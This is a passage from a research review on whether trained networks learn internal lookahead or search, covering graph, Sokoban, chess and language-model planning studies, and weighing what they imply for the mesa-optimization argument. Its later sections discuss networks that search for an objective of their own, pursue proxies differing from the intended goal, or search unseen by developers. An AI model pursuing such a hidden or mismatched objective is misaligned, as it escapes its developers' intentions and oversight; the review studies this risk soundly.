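*Best-of-Depth* (Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, using problems that have several solutions. In one problem, the model receives a 10 × 10 board with five queens and must add five more so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. It outputs a complete board after every pass. Standard training corrects only the last output. Their method instead corrects the output closest to the given solution, so different passes can produce different solutions. Over 64 passes, models trained this way found 91% of all valid boards, compared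 with 46% for standard training.

These models generate alternatives, which is one part of search, but a separate program has to check which boards are valid. The results don't show that the model evaluates its proposals or uses one failure to choose the next. All the models in the comparison were looped, so the gain comes from the training objective, not looping. Four separate attempts of 16 passes each also found more solutions than one attempt of 64 passes.

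A more direct test would be to repeat the balanced graph sweep by Saparov and colleagues with looped transformers, but nobody appears to have published this. Frydenlund notes that fewer than 20% of those runs succeeded on balanced graphs with more than 40 vertices, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Researchers could compare eight separate layers with two layers run four times and with two layers run once, using many seeds and several learning rates. The share of successful runs would show whether looping helps models learn the method during training.

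Researchers could use the same networks to test extrapolation. The ordinary six-layer network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 performed at chance on lookaheads of 20. If a looped network trained on the same problems solved the harder ones with extra passes, it would have extended its method to graphs with real branches. It might still be working backward from the goal, so researchers would also have to trace its computation to see whether it compares the branches.

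## Chess and language models compared across sizes

Researchers designed most of the tasks described so far to test lookahead. Chess networks and language models have other purposes, but many come in several sizes, which allows comparison. Larger chess networks play better, and larger language models are better at choosing a word such as "an" to suit a noun they have not yet written. Neither result shows that larger models search more, because the best evidence of lookahead in chess comes from a single network and the language tasks don't require a model to compare alternatives.

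### Imitating a chess engine

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers to imitate Stockfish 16, a chess program that searches through many continuations. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion training examples. The network receives a position and one move, and predicts Stockfish's estimate in a single pass. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, so the moves are compared outside the network.

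| Player | Elo rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Based on their Elo ratings, the largest network should take about 83% of the points against the smallest, but only about 9% against Stockfish. Doubling the network from 136 to 270 million parameters added 40 Elo points. At that rate, matching Stockfish would take about ten more doublings, or a network of nearly 300 billion parameters. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether more scale would close the gap at all.

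Larger networks performed better only with enough training data. Networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit when trained on 10,000 games, but not when trained on 100,000.

In a separate sweep, the researchers varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. The networks solved 55% of puzzles with two layers, 41% with four, 80% with eight, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. Having at least eight layers clearly helped. The small differences among the networks with eight or more layers may not be meaningful, given the dip at four layers.

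A better architecture can replace some of this scale. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, let the attention stage learn a separate relationship for each pair of squares, because a bishop matters more to distant squares on its diagonal than to some neighbouring squares. In a network with 6 million parameters, this method improved accuracy at predicting a search engine's moves by 1.8 percentage points over a standard way of encoding position. Doubling the network's size added about 1.5 points. Their 240-million-parameter network solved as many puzzles as the largest one from Ruoss and colleagues using a thirtieth of the computation, but most of that saving comes from choosing a move in one pass instead of about twenty.

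As in Sokoban, better scores could come from better heuristics rather than from looking further ahead.

### Lookahead inside one chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines its network with tree search. They studied the network without tree search. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and keeps one vector for each square of the board. To avoid positions that simple heuristics can handle, they used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a smaller version did not.

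In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers tested whether the network uses information about this rook move, the third counting both players' turns, when it chooses the first move. In a technique called activation patching, they ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its activations for a single square and layer into a run on the original position. If the correct first move becomes less likely, the network needed the information that the copy replaced.

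Patching the third move's destination in layer 10 reduced the score of the correct first move by enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. No other square mattered nearly as much, except the first move's destination and the altered square itself. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random parameters.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network uses information about the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh, which is the player's own fourth turn. Cruz also tested positions where two first moves were about equally good. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other. The later moves of both lines therefore affect the choice, which is closer to search than following a single line. But Cruz could not rule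 out that the network relies on sophisticated pattern matching.

Neither study compares networks across a range of sizes. Jenner and colleagues deliberately selected puzzles that the smaller Leela network failed, and they did not test whether it looks less far ahead than the larger one. Ruoss and colleagues have released their networks, so researchers could adapt these tests to networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters.

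A comparison across sizes would have to look inside the networks, because a network can look ahead and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the Leela network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. The network still showed signs of lookahead on these puzzles. Its late layers increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones, and when the researchers counteracted this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A smaller network that fails a puzzle may likewise have had the right move in an intermediate layer.

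Sandmann and colleagues also measured how well the network plays when it is stopped at an earlier layer. Its rating rose from 1117 to 2268 over the last three layers. A network trained with only 12 layers could still play well, because it would learn to choose a good move by its twelfth layer.

### Choosing "a" or "an"

Language models sometimes have to choose a word to suit one that comes later. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model plans for a word if it has an internal representation of that word with two effects:

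- **Forward planning:** The representation causes the model to write the word later.
- **Backward planning:** It also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

The main example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model has to write "an" before it writes the noun. In a similar task, the prompt describes five dogs, four of which leave, and the model has to write "is" before "1". The table shows how often Qwen-3 models of different sizes chose the less common word when it was correct.

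| Parameters | "An" | "Is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Rarely or never |
| 4 billion | Sometimes | Just under half the time |
| 8 billion | Sometimes, and more often than at 4 billion | Always |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Always |

The smaller models could do the arithmetic but could not use the answer one word early to choose the verb. They wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

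To find out how the models predicted the article, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that split a layer's computation into many "features", each ideally representing one concept. They found features for the planned noun, such as "accountant". Setting these to zero made "an" less likely where the model had predicted it correctly. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had failed to predict it, even at 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features did not help. The middle-sized models therefore have part of the mechanism, but fewer of the relevant features are active when they fail.

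The ability to plan depends on the task as well as on model size. In a Spanish version, the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. None chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that called for it, and Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features.

### Planning a rhyme

In a rhyming couplet, a model can plan further ahead by choosing the last word of the second line before writing the rest of that line. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found a feature for "rabbit" that shaped the words leading up to that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3, using 985 first lines.

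The 14-billion-parameter model produced a correct rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning by their definition. But the rest of the new line did not lead to the new rhyme any better than the original line did, so they found no strong backward planning. The larger models seem to generate most of the second line first, then retrieve the rhyme from the first line near the end.

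Larger models sometimes prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted the features behind these phrases while the models continued unrelated stories. Larger models more often adapted the preceding words to fit the intended word, but even at 14 billion parameters, only 10% of the outputs made sense, contained the intended word and led up to it.

By contrast, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In one test, they removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the rest. Every model chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words of the second line were enough to make that rhyme more likely.

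The two papers disagree partly because their tests differ. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line makes its own rhyme more likely at all, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether changing the planned rhyme produces a line that suits the new rhyme better than the old line did. The model sizes at which the two papers report planning are therefore not directly comparable.

### Information that a model stores but does not use

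*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) shows why a probe can give a misleading picture of how planning grows with size. Ma and Rui looked for information about the coming rhyme at the line break between the first and second lines. They trained probes to predict the model's eventual rhyme word from its activations there. Then they used activation patching to replace those activations with ones from a prompt with a different rhyme, and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme. They did the same at the last word of the first line.

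| Model | Can a probe read extra information at the line break? | Switches after patching the last word | Switches after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 to 8 billion | No clear sign | 1% to 53% | 2% to 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Yes | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 1 to 12 billion | Yes | 37% to 90% | 0% to 1% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | Yes | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3, 1 to 8 billion | No clear sign | 59% to 87% | 0% to 2% |
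| Llama-3, 70 billion | Yes | 75% | 2% |

"Extra" here means the probe did better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. This advantage grew with size in all three families, but only the largest Gemma model used the rhyme information at the line break. In that model, five attention heads copy the rhyme from the last word of the line to the line break around layer 30. The other models, including a Llama model more than twice as large, continued to retrieve the rhyme from the last word.

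Patching the last word would work even in a model that never plans, because any model needs information about which sound to match. The same is true of the steering experiments by Maar and colleagues, most of which worked best at the last word. Showing planning also requires evidence that the words before the rhyme prepare for it. Ma and Rui did not test for such preparation in Gemma-3-27B. They also used only five pairs of prompts, so their percentages are rough.

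### What else changes with size

Comparing models of different sizes within a family doesn't isolate the effect of depth, width or training. Depth and width usually grow together, as they did in the Qwen models fine-tuned on star graphs. Developers may also train models of different sizes on different amounts of data, or train small models to imitate large ones.

Training can matter even when size stays the same. Hanna and Ameisen compared Qwen-3 models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The untuned models were slightly better at choosing "an", but only the tuned ones became good at choosing "is". They suggest that instruction tuning includes more mathematics, while the "an" sentences are more like ordinary text. The size at which a model begins to plan for a word therefore depends partly on its training data.

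### Do these results contradict the graph experiments?

Larger models did better on most of these tasks, whereas Saparov and colleagues found that larger networks were no better at learning to find paths. But the tasks require different abilities. To choose "an", a model has to work out "accountant" from the description, then the article from "accountant". Kohli and colleagues' question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is similar. Both take two dependent steps, and neither requires the model to compare two routes.

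A larger model can be more reliable on two-step problems without learning ten-step problems much more easily. The star-graph results for Qwen models fit this view, since a model with about four times the parameters managed only one more step. Chess is closer to search because a player has to compare alternative moves, but the chess comparisons across model sizes measure only playing strength.

The two kinds of experiment agree more closely on the role of training. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that language models learn planning late because next-token training gives them hints, which Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed for failures on star graphs. If a model fails to predict "an", training still supplies the word before the model predicts the next one. A model that learns from its own outputs, as in some reinforcement learning, has to continue from its mistakes, so planning may help it more. If so,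 a change in training could produce planning in smaller models, as it did on star graphs.

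## What the results imply for mesa-optimization arguments

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may produce mesa-optimizers, networks that search for actions that score well on an objective of their own. The experiments show that networks can compute many steps ahead, but that ordinary training often fails to produce networks that do. They provide almost no evidence about what objective a searching network would have. The results make mesa-optimizers somewhat less likely, but a single negative sweep is weak evidence.

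### The argument in five premises

The argument comes down to these premises:

1. Hard and varied tasks reward search, because a network that searches can work out a good action in a situation it has never met.
2. Search is a compact policy, since a short procedure replaces a long list of responses, and training favours compact policies.
3. Larger models can represent a search procedure.
4. Training will find it.
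5. The objective that guides the search may differ from the one the developers intended.

Hubinger and colleagues offer these as hypotheses and write that the conditions under which training finds mesa-optimizers are "very poorly understood".

They support the first premise with a simple model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. It costs f(x) bits to produce a network that can do x bits of its own search in each situation. Training divides the remaining bits among the N situations, so the best x is the one that maximizes

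(P − f(x)) / N + x

As the number of situations N grows, the first term shrinks and the network's own search matters more, by an amount that depends on f. If P is 1,000 and f(x) = x², the best x rises from 5 bits with 10 situations to 30 bits with 60. If f(x) = 2ˣ instead, it rises only from 3.9 bits to 6.4.

The graph experiments give some idea of how f might behave. In the cycle task of Abbe and colleagues, the training needed grew roughly exponentially with distance, but on a related task, adding easier problems reduced the growth to a polynomial. The comparison is loose, because one bit of search is not the same as one step of lookahead. Still, it points to a gap in the model, which assumes that f hardly depends on the environment. If a more varied environment also contains easier problems, variety reduces the training needed to learn search, and the case for the first premise is stronger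 than the model implies.

To argue for the second premise, Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that trains on a single long maze. A list of every turn takes longer to describe than a general method for solving mazes, so strong enough pressure towards short descriptions could produce a network that solves all mazes. The closest experiments don't support this. The networks of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, trained on a single graph, learned a kind of map instead of a way to trace paths, and a good map can also be a compact policy.

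### Conditions on the task and the training process

Hubinger and colleagues expect search mainly in tasks with many different situations that share a structure, such as chess, where one strategy works in an enormous number of positions. They suggest that developers could make mesa-optimizers less likely by training separate systems on narrow tasks. They also point out that developers usually use far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favours a network of finely tuned heuristics.

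The sweeps bear most directly on two of the conditions on training, model capacity and reachability. Model capacity is the range of algorithms a network can represent, and a wider range is more likely to include a mesa-optimizer. But a tight limit on size pushes training towards compressed policies, so enlarging a network could remove some of the pressure towards search.

Reachability is how easily training can get to an algorithm. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it needs a route along which performance rises more or less steadily. There may be no such route to search, because much of the procedure may have to be in place before it helps at all. In the cycle task and the star graphs with one fixed branch length, much of the procedure does have to be in place first.

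The other conditions pull in different directions:

- A bias towards simple solutions, including one imposed by sharing parameters between layers, favours search.
- A limit on running time works against search, because precomputed heuristics are faster.
- Memory that lasts from one step to the next loosens this limit.
- A search algorithm that programmers build into the system leaves less for the network to learn. The Leela chess network is a partial counterexample, since it normally works with a tree search and yet looks ahead on its own.
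- Tasks that involve predicting people may favour search, because a network could reuse its model of how people choose. None of the sweeps varies this condition, although it could matter for language models.

### Which premises the results test

| Result | Premise | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Constructions based on path doubling | 3 | A modest number of layers is enough for long paths |
| Balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 20 | 3 and 4 | Small networks can represent and learn long lookahead, but extra width does not help them learn it |
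| Cycle task and star graphs of one fixed length | 4 | Training fails well below the depth the network can handle |
| Language models fine-tuned on star graphs | 4 | Larger models learn one or two more steps |
| Sokoban networks | 1 and 4 | A varied task can produce a limited form of search |
| Small maze networks and networks trained on a single graph | 2 | Training may find a method that is cheaper than comparing routes |
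| Chess and language models of different sizes | 4 | Little, because the comparisons across sizes do not measure search |

A negative sweep does not refute the third premise. Xu and colleagues' small transformer could not learn four steps from answers alone, but it handled six steps on graphs with two branches after the researchers taught it the method in writing. The sweep does weaken the inference that training will find a method because the network can represent it.

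No result in the table is evidence for or against the fifth premise. Hubinger and colleagues base it on the fact that training selects a network for its outputs, whatever objective produces them. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent whose objective is to press the button will behave identically to one whose objective is to have the lamp on, so a reward for light cannot favour either agent. Sweeps that measure how many steps a network looks ahead cannot detect such differences in objectives.

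A negative sweep might strengthen the fifth premise for the mesa-optimizers that do arise. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a network with little time to compute benefits from pursuing a proxy, a simpler aim that usually correlates with the training objective, because it doesn't have to work out how each action serves that objective. They compare this with people, who want food and avoid pain without calculating the effect on their number of descendants. If networks can search only a few steps ahead, fewer of them may be mesa-optimizers, but those few may be more likely to pursue proxies.

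### The case that mesa-optimizers are less likely

In the graph experiments, networks learned long lookahead only when the training data suited it, and making the networks larger did little to change that. When training succeeded, the networks often worked backward from the goal or filled in dead ends rather than comparing alternatives. Both findings make it less likely that ordinary training produces a mesa-optimizer by accident.

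Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) gives a reason to expect this. Vendrov defines search as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best one. A brute-force search is often the shortest program for a hard problem, but only because program length ignores running time. Deep learning has fixed limits on computation and memory. In Vendrov's example, a network has at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million operations per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory, and training selects for the parameters that give the best approximate answer within those limits. Any computation the network uses for search is unavailable for better heuristics. He argues that evolution is a poor guide here because it had to fit the design of the brain into a short genome, while modern networks have parameters to spare.

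Vendrov makes an exception for problems with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where heuristics save no computation. The evidence on this exception is mixed. Alternative routes do compete inside the Sokoban networks, which trained on hundreds of thousands of random levels. The network of Bansal and colleagues also trained on random mazes, but it behaved much like a dead-end-filling algorithm. Those mazes did have a regularity to exploit, since each had only one route between any two points.

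John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defends the original argument by rejecting this picture of search. People rarely generate whole plans and score them. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store first finds a gap in the calendar, ignoring everything else, then picks a store near wherever they will be. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves it. Such a process can apply itself to each part of a problem, so one reusable procedure is more compact than many specialized ones. It can also produce its own heuristics by dropping constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the goal, which helps in choosing the corridor to try first.

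In a comment on that essay, Vendrov wrote that it had moved him substantially towards expecting inner search. He still rejected the claim that gradient descent favours short programs, and he thought the point about reuse applied only to recurrent networks. As NicholasKees and janus (2022) explain in *Searching for Search*, layers in an ordinary transformer do not share parameters, so a transformer that needs the same subroutine at several points has to learn it separately for each one.

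Later experiments support this point about reuse. Looped transformers learned to combine stored facts that ordinary transformers could not combine, and they learned to follow a cycle over a wider range of learning rates. But these tasks involve following one chain, so the results show that sharing layers helps a network repeat a step, not that it leads to the general procedure Wentworth describes. In one of the robot mazes, the 4-layer critic seemed to use his heuristic without the search that should go with it, judging positions by their straight-line distance from the goal and ignoring the wall in between.

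### Replies to that case

Probably the best reply is that natural data mix easy and hard problems, as the training data in the successful experiments did. Frydenlund's networks failed on branches of four vertices until the training data included shorter branches, and then they succeeded every time. But a mixture also has to contain enough hard problems. The naive graphs of Saparov and colleagues also mixed the two, but long lookaheads were so rare that the network did not learn to handle them. Ordinary text may be more like the naive graphs than the balanced ones, which would fit the poor results on two-lookup questions in *Physics of Language Models*.

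Defenders of the argument can also say that a single forward pass is the wrong place to look for search, because recurrence and written reasoning supply the missing steps. The Sokoban networks, which carry their state from one move to the next, provide the best evidence of learned search so far. But looped transformers gained a few steps from extra passes and then got worse. Written reasoning helped more, raising the fine-tuned Qwen models from at most five steps to twenty.

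If models need written reasoning to search, however, developers can read at least part of the search. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model cannot do the task without it. This reply therefore preserves the claim that AI systems will search, but weakens the worry that they will do so unseen. The worry about objectives remains, because the parameters still determine the written search's objective.

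A third objection is that results from small models may not hold for large ones. Saparov and colleagues accept that much larger models might acquire the ability to search, and Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Performance on star graphs improved somewhat with size. At the rate seen in the two Qwen families, ten more steps would require a model about a million times larger. But two comparisons are too few to support such a forecast, and GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o without any training on the task. If small networks are a poor guide to large ones, though, the Sokoban network, with 1.3 million parameters, is also weak evidence that large models will search.

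Failure on an adversarial task may also be weak evidence about typical tasks. Xu and colleagues disagree. They regard star graphs as a lower bound on difficulty because each extra step only repeats the same simple computation, so failure even here should be informative. The method is indeed simple to carry out, but it is unusually hard to learn from star graphs of one fixed length, because they give no credit for partial progress. Real tasks often do give such credit, as Sokoban does for each box on a target.

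But typical tasks also contain the kinds of shortcuts, such as counting edges, that researchers removed from the graphs. A typical task may therefore make search both easier to learn and less necessary. Failure on star graphs is weak evidence about typical tasks, but that doesn't mean training on them produces search.

### Would success count as mesa-optimization?

A network that solves every problem in a sweep may still not be a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimizer to represent an objective explicitly and use it to compare options, and neither path merging nor dead-end filling has to rank outcomes by how good they are.

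| Network | Alternatives it represents | How it settles on one | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph networks that merge paths | Sets of connected vertices | Unknown | The input |
| Maze network that resembles dead-end filling | None found | Removes dead ends | The input |
| Sokoban DRC(3,3) | Competing routes for a box | The strongest route suppresses the others | Training |
| Leela chess network | Later moves from two lines of play | Unknown | Training |

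The source of the goal matters because a network that receives its goal in the input has less opportunity to acquire one of its own. Wentworth would interpret this differently, because he considers the ability to accept a new goal the distinguishing feature of general-purpose search, and a graph network accepts any vertex as its goal. But it does so only for graphs listed in its input, a much narrower class of problems than he has in mind.

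The Sokoban network is the best candidate for a mesa-optimizer. Before the study of it appeared, coauthor Adrià Garriga-Alonso predicted in the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* that such a network would contain candidate plans and evaluations of them. Taufeeque and colleagues have since found competing routes in the network, but a route's strength is only a rough guide to its value. Whether this counts as an objective depends on how strictly we read the definition.

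Research on maze-solving transformers has so far revealed more about how they represent mazes than about whether they search. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) could reconstruct an entire maze from the activations at a single token. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) studied two transformers with six layers and about 19 million parameters, which solved 97% and 94% of mazes. Attention heads in the first layer combine information about the two cells that each passage joins. Editing the resulting features made a network choose a path as though the maze had a different layout, and adding a passage worked better than removing one. A network needs some such representation to plan a route, but finding one doesn't show whether the network compares routes or follows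 a simpler rule.

Failing to find search is also weak evidence that it is absent. NicholasKees and janus warn that an experiment usually tests something narrower than the question it is meant to answer. A probe may test for complete candidate routes while the network works with constraints, such as a bottleneck that every route must pass through. The evidence against search in these networks is therefore weaker than the evidence that they look ahead.

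In *Searching for Searching for Search*, Rubi Hudson (2024) doubts that looking for search in networks is worthwhile. Hudson tried to write a definition that covers every search algorithm and concluded that it was too broad to help recognise search in a network. Many of the algorithms it covers also imply no overarching goal, so finding one would not show researchers what the network's goal is. Hudson suggests looking for smaller operations instead, such as generating, comparing and eliminating options. The graph and maze results fit this advice, since researchers can identify merging and elimination in them without agreeing on whether the whole process is search.

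Researchers could test the fifth premise by turning the red-door example into a graph problem. In every training graph, the named goal would also be the vertex with the most incoming edges. In the test graphs, the named goal would lie on one branch and the vertex with the most incoming edges on another. A network that chose the second branch would have learned the wrong goal. If it also compared branches internally, it would be a small, harmless example of the mesa-optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues worry about.

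### How far a negative sweep should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks a sweep over small networks would have an 80% chance of coming out negative if large networks do not learn to search in ordinary training, and a 50% chance if they do. The 50% figure is high because a sweep can easily miss a real benefit of scale. The main sweep of Saparov and colleagues, for example, varied width but not depth, used one learning rate and had four seeds per size.

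By Bayes' rule, a negative result multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625. A positive result multiplies them by 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5.

| Probability that large networks learn to search, before the sweep | After a negative result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 96% |
| 70% | 59% | 85% |
| 50% | 38% | 71% |
| 30% | 21% | 52% |
| 10% | 6% | 22% |

A reader who starts at 50% should drop to 38%. A second negative sweep would lower this to 28% if its errors were independent of the first. If it used the same kind of data and training settings, it should hardly change the estimate, because the reader would expect it to be negative again under either hypothesis.

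The effect on the whole argument is smaller in absolute terms, because the probability of search is multiplied by two others that the sweep doesn't change. Suppose the reader also gives a 60% chance that a network that searches has its own objective, and a 50% chance that this objective differs from the intended one. The probability of a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%, before the sweep and about 11.5% after it.

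A negative result from a better sweep would justify a larger update. Such a sweep would mix easy and hard problems, vary depth and width separately, tune the learning rate for each size and run enough seeds to detect a moderate benefit. If large networks do learn to search, it would be much less likely to miss it. If the chance of a negative result were 20% when large networks learn to search and still 80% when they don't, a negative result would lower the same reader's probability that they learn to search from 50% to 20%, and the probability of a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective from 15% to 6%.
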